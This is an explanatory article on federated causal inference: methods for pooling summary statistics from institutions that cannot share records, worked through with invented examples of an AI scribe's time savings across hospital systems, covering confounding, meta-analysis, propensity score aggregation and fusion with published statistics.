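# Pooling summary statistics to measure an AI system's effects across institutions that cannot share records

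## What is measured, and why the records stay apart

Federated causal inference is a branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a treatment, policy or tool from records that several institutions hold and cannot merge. Each institution analyses its own records and sends a coordinator only numbers computed from many of them, which the coordinator combines into one estimate. Statisticians built most of these methods to compare drugs and vaccines. Hospitals, schools and firms that use AI systems now have much the same problem when measuring the effects of those systems.

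Suppose five hospital systems have all bought the same AI scribe, a program that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Each wants to know how many minutes of note-writing the scribe saves. The smallest has given it to sixty clinicians, too few to tell a real saving from ordinary variation between clinicians. The five together have about six hundred users, which might be enough. But the records show what particular clinicians did with particular patients, and they are not allowed to leave the system that holds them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference*, list privacy legislation, commercial sensitivity and the volume of the data among the reasons institutions keep records apart.

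Each institution that holds its own records is a *site*. *Individual records* have one row per person, visit or clinician. *Summary statistics* are numbers computed from many records, such as means or regression coefficients. In a *federated analysis*, each site keeps its records and shares only summary statistics.

### The deployment effect

Statisticians define the saving by comparing two versions of each clinician's month. Y(1) is the minutes a day the clinician would spend on notes with the scribe, and Y(0) is the minutes a day without it. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the scribe's effect on that clinician. Nobody can observe it, because the clinician works through the month only once. But an average over many people can be estimated, so the target is the *deployment effect*, which is the average difference in an outcome between having the AI tool in use and not having it, for a stated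 population.

Whether an AI system helped can depend on which outcome an institution cares about. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a trial can show that AI summaries save documentation time without showing that they preserve clinical meaning. They also cite a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. A general-purpose GPT-4 interface raised the students' scores during practice, but the same students did worse than the control group once they lost access to it.

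The condition without the AI system needs to be defined just as carefully. A hospital whose clinicians already dictate to human scribes has less typing to save than one whose clinicians type everything, so the same software can have a smaller effect at the first hospital without working any worse.

### Why accuracy is a different quantity

Developers usually report a model's accuracy by running it on stored cases with known answers and computing a score such as the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that good scores may not lead to better clinical outcomes. An AI tool helps a patient only if it changes somebody's actions for the better.

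*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a causal diagram in which the model's prediction influences the clinician's action, and the action influences the outcome, so that "the decision-maker, not the model, is the final conduit of change". Two models can therefore make the same prediction for a patient and still lead to different outcomes. For example, if one of them flags every patient as high-risk, clinicians soon learn to discount its alarms, including the correct ones.

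A model can perform much better alone than it does with its users. Mukundan and colleagues describe a preregistered study by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources, partly because users left out information and partly because they did not follow good recommendations. Newer models may well be better at drawing the missing facts out of people, but there would still be reason to test model and user together.

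A trial with a good result supports what Mukundan and colleagues call the "combination of model, clinicians, and workflow actually tested". This complicates combining evidence across sites. Five hospital systems that buy the same AI scribe share the software, but each has its own clinicians and workflow, so the effect may not be the same in all five.

### Randomization, confounding and adjustment

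The cleanest way to estimate a deployment effect is to assign the tool at random. The two groups then differ only by chance, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the effect. In a small trial, chance can still leave the groups unbalanced. Zhang and colleagues note that running a new trial for every update to a model is typically infeasible, so a trial's result may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

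Most hospitals do not randomize who gets the scribe. They offer it, and some clinicians take it up. Suppose that 60% of those who take it up are fast writers, compared with 30% of those who don't, and that fast writers spend 20 fewer minutes a day on notes whatever software they have. A plain comparison of the two groups then overstates the scribe's saving by 20 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 6 minutes. If the true saving is 12 minutes, the comparison shows 18. This distortion is called *confounding*, and it occurs when a characteristic influences both who gets the tool and the outcome. In general, the error equals the effect of the omitted characteristic on the outcome, multiplied by the difference in its average between the groups.

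The usual remedy is to adjust for measured characteristics, or *covariates*. The analyst compares users with non-users who have the same characteristics x, and then averages those comparisons over the population:

τ = Σ p(x) · (m₁(x) − m₀(x))

Here τ is the deployment effect, p(x) is the share of the population with characteristics x, and m₁(x) and m₀(x) are the average outcomes among those people with and without the tool. Guo and colleagues list the conditions under which the formula is correct. No unmeasured factor may influence both whether a person uses the tool and the outcome, every kind of person must have some chance of being in either group, and the recorded outcome must be the one that the person's actual treatment produced.

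A scribe study at a single site, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (2025), gives an idea of what adjustment involves in practice. Its models took account of:

- sex, years since training, specialty and type of clinician
- whether the clinician worked in a hospital-based clinic
- a score for proficiency with the record software
- each clinician's own value of the outcome before the scribe arrived

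The last item probably does the most to account for fast writers. None of the items measures enthusiasm for new software, and a clinician who is keen to try a scribe may also be using other ways to save time. Adding every available variable is not safe either. Mukundan and colleagues warn that adjusting for a common effect of two other variables can introduce bias.

Federated analysis also requires all the sites to compute the same thing. Target trial emulation, which *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) recommends for AI studies without randomization, helps with this. The analyst first writes down the trial that would have answered the question: who is eligible, what the comparison is, when follow-up starts, how long it lasts, and what action the model's output triggers. The analyst then imitates that trial as closely as possible with existing records. If one hospital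 starts follow-up on the day a clinician receives the scribe and another on the day the clinician first uses it, their numbers will look alike but measure different things.

### Why one site is rarely enough

Suppose note-writing time varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of 100 minutes a day. With sixty users and sixty non-users, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is 100 × √(2/60), or about 18 minutes, more than the scribe is likely to save. With six hundred in each group, it falls to just under 6 minutes. Adjusting for each clinician's earlier habits reduces both standard errors, but the larger study's is still smaller.

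Effects on serious outcomes are much harder to detect. If an AI alert cuts deaths from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial needs about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few hospitals could enroll that many patients alone.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health, and three more measured processes such as workflow. The other three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Only nine of the 34 trials enrolled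 more than 500 people.

These counts are probably too low. The researchers found trials through registry links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any unlinked trial that a hospital ran after a device reached the market. But it would take a great many such trials to change the conclusion. Abulibdeh and colleagues blame financial incentives, a lenient approval route and the logistics of running trials at many centers. Federated analysis can ease the logistics, but it does not give a manufacturer a reason to measure its device's effects.

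### Whose effect?

Once several sites take part, "the effect" is ambiguous. Take two of the hospital systems, A and B, with invented numbers:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 200 | 1,800 |
| Share in primary care | 80% | 20% |
| Minutes saved per day, primary care | 20 | 20 |
| Minutes saved per day, specialists | 10 | 10 |
| Deployment effect at the site | 18 | 12 |

The software has the same effect on a given kind of clinician at both hospitals, but the deployment effect is 18 minutes at A and 12 at B. The average over all 2,000 clinicians is 12.6 minutes, close to B's figure because B employs most of them. Weighting the two hospitals equally gives an average of 15 minutes. All four numbers are correct, but they suit different users. A's management needs the figure for A. An association that wants to know the total time saved across its members needs the average over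 clinicians. A hospital outside the group that wants to know what to expect might look first at the equally weighted average.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) pooled the records of five US academic health systems, chosen partly for their willingness to share data. Of the 8,581 clinicians, 5,392 came from one system.

When a single institution wants its own answer, it is the *target site*, and the others that contribute information are *source sites*. The estimate that the target site can make from its own records alone is the *target-only estimate*, which is the baseline that information from the source sites has to improve on.

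### How sites differ

The difference between A and B in the table is a *covariate shift*, a difference between sites in the mix of people, staff or cases. It changes the average time saved because specialty is an *effect modifier*, a characteristic that the size of the effect depends on. If the scribe saved everyone the same number of minutes, the mix of staff would not affect the average.

A covariate shift of this kind is easy to correct. Suppose A has too few users to measure its own saving and B is the source site. B reports a saving of 20 minutes for primary care and 10 for specialists. A weights the two by its own mix and gets the correct average saving, 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 minutes. The calculation relies on *transportability*, the assumption that a stated quantity, here the saving within each specialty, has the same value at two sites.

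That assumption can fail. Say that primary care clinicians without the AI scribe spend 100 minutes a day on notes at A and only 70 at B, because B already employs human scribes. This is an *outcome shift*, a difference in outcomes among people with the same measured characteristics and the same treatment. The shift doesn't affect the estimate if the AI scribe brings A's clinicians down to 80 minutes and B's down to 50, since the saving is 20 minutes at each. But if B's clinicians come down only to 65, because the human scribes had already removed most of the typing, B reports a saving of 5 minutes for primary care, and A's calculation gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 minutes instead of 18.

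This is *negative transfer*, where adding another site makes the estimate worse than the target-only estimate. A could catch the mistake by checking B's figures against its own if it had enough clinicians to measure the saving well, but it used B's figures because it had too few.

The remaining condition is *overlap*. Every kind of case found at the target site must also occur, with the tool and without it, in the data that the analysis uses. If A wants to know what the scribe does for its resident physicians and B never gave the scribe to a resident, B's records can't show this, however many there are. An analyst could only guess that residents respond like other clinicians. Thin overlap is also a problem because many methods weight each user of the tool by one over the probability that such a person would use it. A resident with a 1-in-100 chance of having the scribe gets a weight of 100,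 and the whole estimate may depend on that one person's data for the month.

### What a site can send

How much of this a coordinator can detect or correct depends on what each site releases. Roughly from least to most revealing, site B could send:

1. **An effect with its standard error.** B reports a saving of 12 minutes with a standard error of 3. A coordinator can average this with other sites' figures but cannot tell why B's is lower than A's.
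2. **Covariate means**, such as the 20% of clinicians who work in primary care. These expose the covariate shift. They do not say how much the saving depends on specialty.
3. **Regression coefficients.** B fits a model and reports that the scribe saves specialists 10 minutes and primary care clinicians 10 more. A can put in its own mix of staff and get 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18.
4. **Cross-product matrices.** For every pair of columns in its data, B multiplies the two values in each record and adds up the products. Ten covariates, a column for the scribe and a constant give 78 different sums, and the outcome adds 12 more. From these the coordinator can compute the coefficients of any linear regression on those columns, including regressions that B never ran and might not have approved.
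5. **Fitted models**, such as a neural network trained on B's records, which may have thousands of parameters or far more.

Most of the methods that Guo and colleagues compare need only summary statistics, and many of these need only one round of communication. Others pass model parameters back and forth over many rounds, which Guo and colleagues say gives an attacker more material for inferring things about individuals. A few send compressed versions of the records themselves, which can also leak information about individuals.

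The order of the list is only a rough guide, because the size of the group behind a number matters as much as its type. If B has a single resident physician, the cross-product of the resident column with the outcome is that resident's own minutes. A mean for residents, two steps further up the list, would reveal the same thing.

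## Theory: combining estimates when the sites are alike

Suppose two hospital systems have each measured how many minutes a day the AI scribe saves. One reports 12 minutes with a standard error of 3, and the other 20 minutes with a standard error of 6. If the true saving is the same at both, the reports differ only by chance, and the problem is how to average them. The theory for this case and for harder versions of it comes from medical studies. The scribe figures in the examples are invented.

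### Inverse-variance weighting

*Inverse-variance weighting* gives each site's estimate a weight of one over its squared standard error. For two sites with estimates τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ and standard errors s₁ and s₂, the combined estimate is

τ̂ = (τ̂₁/s₁² + τ̂₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

and its standard error is 1/√(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²). The weights in the example are 1/9 and 1/36, so the more precise report counts four times as much. The average is (4 × 12 + 20)/5 = 13.6 minutes, with a standard error of 2.7. A plain average of the two reports would have a standard error of 3.4, which is worse than the 3 that the first hospital system had by itself.

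No other weights give a smaller variance. If the first report gets a share w of the weight, the variance of the average is 9w² + 36(1 − w)², which is smallest at w = 0.8. Khellaf, Bellet and Josse (2024), in *Federated Causal Inference*, prove more generally that when all the sites share one true effect, no weighted average of their estimates has a smaller variance than this one. Each site sends only two numbers, once. The method is standard in *meta-analysis*, the usual way of combining the results of separate medical studies.

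The formula weights sites by precision and ignores how many people each one serves, which introduces no bias if the true effect is the same everywhere. In the example of hospitals A and B, the scribe saves 18 minutes for A's 200 clinicians and 12 minutes for B's 1,800, because A has more primary care staff. The average over all 2,000 clinicians is 12.6 minutes. Suppose A gave the scribe to half its clinicians and B to only a tenth. The precision of a comparison between two groups grows roughly with n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of clinicians and p is the share who have the scribe. That gives A a weight of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 and B a weight of 1,800 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 162. A then has 24% of the weight with 10% of the clinicians, and the average comes out at 13.4 minutes. This error remains however many records the sites collect. Weighting each site by its number of records removes it,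 as Khellaf and colleagues show, but makes the estimate noisier.

### Sums that rebuild the pooled regression

Sites that fit the same linear regression can get exactly the estimates that pooled records would give, which is better than averaging their separate effects.

Put the records in a table X, with a row for each clinician and a column for each variable, including a column of ones and a column marking who has the scribe. Let y be the list of outcomes. The regression coefficients are

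β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

XᵀX is the cross-product matrix from section 1, and Xᵀy holds each column's cross-product with the outcome. Every entry in both is a sum over clinicians, so each hospital computes its own XᵀX and Xᵀy, and the coordinator adds them up and solves for β̂. In *Achieving Secure and Differentially Private Computations in Multiparty Settings* (2017), each party also shares yᵀy, the sum of the squared outcomes, which the coordinator needs for the standard errors. This raises the count in section 1 from 90 numbers to 91, regardless of how many clinicians the hospital employs.

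The match between the estimate from summary statistics and the estimate from pooled records is mathematically exact. *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* reports one regression on patient data run both ways, and the two estimates of the treatment's coefficient differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is a computer's rounding error.

The same sums can also be used to fit a separate baseline for each hospital. Adding a column that marks one hospital's clinicians requires no new information, because within that hospital it is identical to the intercept's column of ones. *DLMM as a lossless one-shot algorithm* extends the idea to models that treat the differences between sites as random draws from a common distribution. Its developers used it, with one round of communication, to study how long 120,609 COVID-19 patients from 11 data sources stayed in hospital.

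Yes-or-no outcomes such as death are harder to pool because analysts usually model them with logistic regression, in which each record's weight in the sums depends on the coefficients the analyst is estimating. The sites therefore have to recompute and resend their sums for each new guess at the coefficients. *A distributed regression analysis application based on SAS software. Part I* (2018) describes programs for both linear and logistic regression, with one package for the analysis center and one for the sites.

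Combining the sums reproduces the pooled regression exactly, including its faults. If nobody recorded which clinicians write fast, the estimate from pooled records would overstate the saving, and so will the estimate from the sums. *CEDAR* (2022) also warns that releasing the sums may disclose patients' private data.

### One round of exchange or many

Khellaf and colleagues compare three ways of combining randomized trials of the same treatment at several sites. All three use the same underlying analysis, which fits one linear regression to the treated people and another to the untreated, uses them to predict each person's outcome with and without treatment, and averages the difference.

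In a meta-analysis, each site does all of this alone and sends its effect. In a *one-shot* analysis, each site sends its regression coefficients, and the coordinator averages them and returns the average. Each site then uses the average to compute an effect for its own people and sends that effect back. Despite its name, this takes two rounds of communication. In a *multi-round* analysis, the coordinator sends a first guess at the coefficients. Each site adjusts the guess to fit its own records a little better and returns it, the coordinator averages the results, and the cycle repeats until the coefficients barely change.

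The one-shot analysis can match the pooled regression exactly if the coordinator weights each site's coefficients by the inverse of their variance matrix. This is inverse-variance weighting applied to all the coefficients at once. In a linear regression, that inverse is the site's cross-product matrix XᵀX divided by the noise variance. Multiplying XᵀX by the site's coefficients gives Xᵀy, so the coordinator adds the same sums as before.

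| Method | What each site sends | Rounds | Can a site with fewer records than covariates take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | Its effect and standard error | 1 | No |
| One-shot | Coefficients and their variance matrix, then an effect | 2 | No |
| Multi-round | Updated coefficients, many times, then an effect | Often dozens or more | Yes |
| Cross-product sums | XᵀX and Xᵀy, for treated and untreated people separately | 1 | Yes |

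A meta-analysis is less precise than the pooled estimate when the sites treat different shares of their people. If σ² is the noise variance and p is the share treated overall, noise adds σ²/(n·p(1 − p)) to the variance of the pooled estimate. For a meta-analysis weighted by number of records, noise adds σ²/n multiplied by the average of 1/(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) over the sites, where pₖ is the share treated at site k. If every site treats half its people, both terms equal 4σ²/n. But if one of two equally large hospitals gives the scribe to 90% of its clinicians and the other to 10%, the pooled term is still 4σ²/n while the meta-analysis term is 11.1σ²/n, which makes the standard error about two-thirds larger.

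A single randomized trial run at many hospitals gains nothing from further exchange between them if each hospital has the same odds of treatment and plenty of records. Khellaf and colleagues recommend a meta-analysis in that case.

The extra precision in the 90% and 10% example comes from comparing people across hospitals. Most of the scribe users are at one hospital and most of the non-users are at the other, and a meta-analysis never compares them. That comparison can be biased when the hospitals' baselines differ. In section 1's outcome shift, the scribe saves 20 minutes at both hospitals, but the baselines are 100 and 70 minutes. If 10% of clinicians have the scribe at the first hospital and 90% at the second, users average 53 minutes across the two hospitals and non-users average 97. The pooled comparison then shows a saving of 44 minutes, more than double the true saving, while a meta-analysis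 shows 20.

The remedy is to give each hospital its own baseline in the regression. That removes the comparisons between hospitals, which account for most of the advantage over meta-analysis. When Khellaf and colleagues simulated sites with different baselines, the meta-analysis was nearly as precise as the corrected multi-round analysis, and the corrected one-shot analysis was generally worse than both.

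They conclude that extra rounds are essential when some sites have fewer records than covariates, because such a site cannot fit its own regression. For a linear regression, though, one round of sharing cross-product sums is enough. A clinic with five clinicians and ten covariates can still compute its sums, and only the total over all clinics has to contain enough information to solve for the coefficients.

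Extra rounds of communication help more with logistic regression or a neural network, where no fixed set of sums is enough. They can also reduce the amount of data sent when there are very many covariates. With 1,000 covariates, the cross-product matrix has about half a million distinct entries, while each round requires sending roughly a thousand numbers.

Privacy is a weaker reason for choosing many rounds. If each site takes one adjustment step per round in a linear regression, its reply depends on its records only through their cross-product sums. With ten covariates, a coordinator could usually solve for those sums from about thirteen replies, even though the site had declined to send them.

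### Combining treatment probabilities

Without randomization, the analysis has to correct for who takes up the scribe. Many methods use the *propensity score* e(x), the probability that a person with characteristics x gets the treatment. A common estimator computes the following quantity for each record and averages it:

m₁(x) − m₀(x) + W·(Y − m₁(x))/e(x) − (1 − W)·(Y − m₀(x))/(1 − e(x))

W is 1 for people who have the tool and 0 for the rest, Y is the outcome, and m₁(x) and m₀(x) are the predicted outcomes with and without the tool. The first two terms are the predicted effect. The others correct it using each person's prediction error, which gets more weight the less likely that person was to be in the group they were in. The average approaches the true average effect as the sample grows if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct, a property called *double robustness*.

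Xiong, Koenecke and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Causal Inference in Heterogeneous Observational Data*, do this with one message from each site. Each site fits its own propensity and outcome models and sends the coefficients with a matrix that measures how precisely its records determine them. If the same coefficients hold everywhere, the coordinator combines all of them. If some differ, it combines only the shared ones and keeps the others separate for each site. The coordinator averages the sites' effects by inverse variance if both models are the same at all sites, and by number of records if not. With many records at every site, the result is as precise as an analysis of the pooled records.

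Deciding which coefficients to treat as the same across sites can change the answer substantially. Xiong and colleagues used two American insurance-claims databases to study whether alpha blockers, a common class of drugs, protected patients with acute respiratory distress. Ordinary inverse-variance weighting of the coefficients gave a drug effect outside the range of the two databases' separate estimates, which looks impossible for an average. The coefficient for age had opposite signs in the two databases.

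Pooling all the coefficients together can give a combined effect that differs from the effect every site estimated. Suppose two hospitals both estimate that an AI scribe cuts note time by 12 minutes. Primary care clinicians spend 10 minutes more on notes than specialists at the first hospital and 10 minutes less at the second. All four coefficients have the same standard error, and the errors in the scribe and primary care coefficients have a correlation of 0.5 at the first hospital and −0.5 at the second. Inverse-variance weighting of all the coefficients together gives a combined primary care coefficient of zero. Because the errors are correlated, moving the primary care coefficient to zero raises the scribe's estimated saving by 5 minutes at each hospital, so the combined saving is 17 minutes. It would stay at 12 if each hospital kept its own primary care coefficient.

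Khellaf, Bellet and Josse (2025), in *Federated Causal Inference from Multi-Site Observational Data via Propensity Score Aggregation*, do without shared coefficients. Each site estimates its own propensity score eₖ(x) by whatever method suits its records, and the overall score is a mixture:

e(x) = Σ ωₖ(x)·eₖ(x)

The weight ωₖ(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x belongs to site k. The sites estimate these weights without exchanging records by jointly training a classifier to predict which site a person comes from.

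The mixture can restore overlap that no single site has. Suppose two hospitals of equal size have identical staff, and one gave the scribe to 99% of its clinicians and the other to 1%. Each hospital alone has almost nobody in one of the two groups. A non-user at the first hospital has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and so does a user at the second. Across both hospitals, half the clinicians have the scribe, so everybody's weight is 2. The average of 1/(e(1 − e)), which Khellaf and colleagues use to measure poor overlap, falls from 101 at each hospital to 4, the same as in a randomized trial with even odds. They prove that, when the true probabilities are known, the variance of an estimate weighted this way is never larger than that of a meta-analysis, and that the two are equal if all sites have the same propensity score.

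This gain has the same source as the gain from pooling trials with different treatment rates. In the example, nearly all the users are at one hospital and nearly all the non-users are at the other, so the estimate is in effect a comparison between hospitals. It is correct only if there is no outcome shift between them. If one hospital employs human scribes and nobody recorded that, the estimate will include any effect the scribes have on the outcome.

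Khellaf and colleagues propose testing the assumption by checking whether people with the same characteristics and the same treatment have the same outcomes at different sites. This test is impossible if one hospital gave the scribe to everyone and the other to no one, which is where the mixture helps most, because no two clinicians at different hospitals then have the same treatment.

The method also needs enough records at each site to estimate the local propensity score, and Guo and colleagues point out that the classifier is another model that can be wrong. The method requires a lot of communication as well. In an analysis of patients at four trauma centers, jointly training the classifier and the outcome models took 5,000 rounds.

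### When the other site published a different number

All of these methods assume that the sites agreed in advance on what to compute. Often a hospital has only its own records and a number someone else has published, which is seldom the one it would have asked for. For example, the target site may want the average effect of the scribe, adjusted for specialty, experience and earlier habits, but the source site has published the scribe's coefficient from a simple regression. The two quantities differ, so inverse-variance weighting does not apply.

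Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Semiparametric Efficient Fusion of Individual Data and Summary Statistics*, solve this by having the target site compute the other number too. The procedure has four steps:

1. From its own records, the target site estimates the effect, τ̂, exactly as it would without outside help.
2. From the same records, it computes its own copy of the published statistic, β̂, by running the regression that the source site ran.
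3. It subtracts the source site's published value, β̃, from β̂.
4. It corrects τ̂ by a fraction of that gap.

As a formula:

τ̂ₑ = τ̂ − M·(β̂ − β̃), where M = Cov(τ̂, β̂) / (Var(β̂) + Var(β̃))

The correction works because τ̂ and β̂ come from the same clinicians, so the same chance events affect both. If the clinicians who got the scribe happened to have a quiet month, both estimates overstate the saving. Comparing β̂ with the published value gives some indication of how far off it is, and M converts that into a correction for τ̂. M is large when the two local estimates rise and fall together, and small when the published value is imprecise.

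The target site can calculate the covariance from its own records using *influence functions*, which give each record's contribution to the error of an estimate. For the effect, the influence function is the per-record quantity in the doubly robust estimator, minus the average effect. For a regression coefficient, it is the record's prediction error multiplied by a weighted combination of its covariates. The target site computes both values for every clinician, takes the covariance between them and divides by the number of clinicians.

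Suppose the target site has 400 records. Its estimate of the effect is 20 minutes, with a standard error of 5. Its simple regression gives a coefficient of 18 minutes, with a standard error of 4.5, and the errors of the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9. The source site ran the simple regression on 1,600 records and published a coefficient of 12 minutes, with a standard error of 2.25.

- The covariance is 0.9 × 5 × 4.5 = 20.25.
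- The variances of the two regression coefficients are 4.5² = 20.25 and 2.25² = 5.06, which add up to 25.31.
- M is 20.25/25.31 = 0.8.
- The corrected effect is 20 − 0.8 × (18 − 12) = 15.2 minutes.

The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(τ̂) − Cov(τ̂, β̂)² / (Var(β̂) + Var(β̃))

In the example, this variance is 25 − 20.25²/25.31 = 8.8, which gives a standard error of 2.97. The target site would need more than 1,100 records of its own to match that precision. Hu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no well-behaved estimator can have a smaller variance if it uses the target site's records and the published statistic and assumes only that the statistic has the same true value at both sites.

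If the two sites are alike and ran the same regression, the variance simplifies to Var(τ̂) × (1 − r²·m/(m + n)), where r is the correlation and n and m are the numbers of records at the target and source sites. Even unlimited source records would lower the standard error in the example only to 5 × √(1 − 0.81) = 2.18, because the simple regression coefficient is imperfectly correlated with the adjusted estimate. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same 1,600 records would lower the standard error only from 5 to 4.47.

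If the source site has published an estimate of the effect itself, β̂ equals τ̂. M is then Var(τ̂)/(Var(τ̂) + Var(β̃)), and the formula reduces to inverse-variance weighting.

### What the published statistic has to satisfy

Only the published statistic has to be transportable, and it does not have to measure an effect. Suppose that fast writers adopt the scribe more often at both hospitals, so that the simple regression overstates the saving. The published coefficient is still usable as long as the overstatement is equal at the two hospitals, because the estimator only compares it with the same coefficient computed at the other hospital, which is overstated by the same amount.

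A randomized trial at the source site could therefore be less suitable than a confounded study. If clinicians at the target site chose whether to use the scribe, the target site's simple regression coefficient is confounded and the trial's is not. The estimator would treat the difference as sampling error at the target site and correct for it.

Mistakes of this kind bias the result. If the true coefficient is h minutes lower at the source site, the corrected effect in the example is 0.8 × h minutes too low on average. The observed gap of 6 minutes is too small to indicate such a difference, since its standard error is about 5 minutes. Hu and colleagues also have an adaptive version that gives less weight to statistics that appear to differ between the two sites.

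Some published statistics don't make an estimate more precise, even when the sites are alike. Suppose the source site regressed note-writing time on specialty and experience but left out the scribe. Hu and colleagues prove that if a linear model with the scribe, specialty and experience is correct, this regression adds nothing to the precision of the scribe's coefficient, however many clinicians it covers. With several source sites, a similar formula gives the gain from each further statistic once the others are in use. A target site can use it to choose which statistics to ask for before it requests any.

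They also show that having the source site's records would not lower the floor if the published statistic is the most precise estimate of its kind that those records allow. This holds only if the analyst assumes nothing more than that the statistic has the same true value at both sites. An analyst who also assumed that similar clinicians benefit equally from the scribe at both hospitals could learn more from the records.

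### The efficiency paradox

Many older methods treat a published statistic as exact. This is reasonable when the statistic comes from a national registry and the target site is a single clinic, but it harms the estimate when the source site is small. In the formula, treating the statistic as exact means setting Var(β̃) to zero. In the example, M then equals 20.25/20.25 = 1, so the target site moves its estimate by the whole 6-minute gap, to 14 minutes.

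Suppose the source site had only 200 records, so that its coefficient has a standard error of 6.36. The standard errors of the corrected effect are then as follows, with other sizes for comparison:

| Records at the source site | Target-only estimate | Published number treated as exact | Hu and colleagues' estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.00 | 6.73 | 4.27 |
| 400 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.86 |
| 1,600 | 5.00 | 3.13 | 2.97 |
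| Unlimited | 5.00 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

With 200 source records, treating the published number as exact gives a less precise estimate than ignoring it. This loss of precision from using extra information is called the *efficiency paradox*. Treating the number as exact replaces the target site's sampling error with the source site's, and a sample of 200 has more sampling error than a sample of 400. In the example, the two approaches are equally precise when the source site has 400 records, as many as the target site.

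An analyst who believes the published number is exact would not notice the problem, because they would calculate the standard error on the same assumption. They would report 2.18 instead of 6.73, so the confidence interval would be about a third of its proper width.

Hu and colleagues' estimator avoids the paradox because M shrinks as the published number becomes less certain. With 200 source records, M is one third, and the estimated effect moves from 20 to 18 minutes.

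The source site therefore has to publish a standard error with its statistic. If it does not, and the two sites are alike, the target site can estimate it by scaling its own standard error for the difference in sample size. In the example, this gives 4.5 × √(400/1,600) = 2.25. With only a rough guess at the standard error, the pooled estimate is still centered on the right value in large samples, but it is no longer guaranteed to be more precise than the target-only estimate.

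### Sites that recorded different covariates

Hu and colleagues' target site can run the source site's regression because it records every variable in it. In a group of hospitals, there may be no site that does. One might record specialty but not earlier note-writing time, while another records years since training only in five-year bands. If each has published the regression that its own data allowed, the scribe's coefficient means something different in every report.

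In Section 1's example of the fast writers, a hospital that never recorded writing speed will report a saving of about 18 minutes instead of the true 12. Its report is a correct estimate of s + 0.3f, where s is the scribe's saving, f is the 20-minute advantage of fast writers, and 0.3 is the difference between users and non-users in the share who write fast. Anyone who knows that difference can use the report.

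Norton, Kraft and colleagues (2026), in *GENMETA-Lite*, published in November 2026, apply this to any number of sites and covariates. They want the coefficients β of a full regression with all the covariates. Site s has fitted a smaller regression with coefficients θ̂ₛ and variance matrix Vₛ. A matrix Aₛ, computed from the variances and covariances of the covariates, converts the full coefficients into the ones that the smaller regression should find, so that θₛ = Aₛβ. The combined estimate is

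β̂ = (Σ AₛᵀVₛ⁻¹Aₛ)⁻¹ Σ AₛᵀVₛ⁻¹θ̂ₛ

When every site uses the full set of covariates, Aₛ drops out and the formula is inverse-variance weighting once more.

Suppose the hospital without data on writing speed reports that the scribe saves 18 minutes, with a standard error of 2. A smaller hospital that recorded writing speed reports coefficients of 14 minutes for the scribe and 20 for fast writers, each with a standard error of 6 and with a correlation of −0.3 between their errors. Plain inverse-variance weighting of the two scribe coefficients gives 17.6 minutes, close to the larger hospital's confounded estimate. GENMETA-Lite uses reasoning similar to Hu and colleagues'. The smaller hospital's figures imply that a regression without writing speed should show 14 + 0.3 × 20 = 20 minutes. The larger hospital found 18, so the formula lowers the 14 by most of that gap, to 12.2 minutes, with a standard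 error of 2.6 if the 0.3 is known exactly.

The method was designed for disease-risk models and was used to build a model of breast cancer risk from five cohorts (313,851 participants in total) that had each recorded a different set of risk factors. GENMETA, an earlier method from the same line of research, computed its estimates iteratively and often failed to converge when there were many studies or covariates. The new formula gives the estimates in one step. It can also handle a covariate that some sites recorded only in bands, by keeping the banded version in those sites' regressions and forcing its coefficient to zero in the full regression.

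The formula assumes a linear model. With yes-or-no outcomes, the estimates in Norton and colleagues' main simulation were about 16% too close to zero on average, which matters when measuring an AI tool's effect on deaths.

The larger requirement is a *reference dataset*, a set of records that contains all the covariates together, from which the analyst computes Aₛ. These records need not include the outcome. For breast cancer, Norton and colleagues assembled a reference dataset from two national health surveys and a screening consortium. They assume that the covariates have the same distribution in the reference dataset and at every site. Where that is doubtful, they suggest reweighting the reference records to resemble each site and asking each site for the covariances of the covariates it has, so that the reference dataset supplies only the covariances between those covariates and the missing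 ones.

For an AI scribe, one of the columns is scribe use, and a national health survey of patients does not record which clinicians have a scribe. The reference dataset would probably have to come from a hospital in the group with complete records, and that hospital's pattern of uptake would then be applied to every hospital. If the hospital without data on writing speed had given the scribe to its slowest writers first, so that users were 30 points less likely to be fast, it would report a saving of about 6 minutes. The formula, still using +0.3, would subtract another 6, leaving an estimated saving of about zero.

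## Theory: estimators for sites that differ

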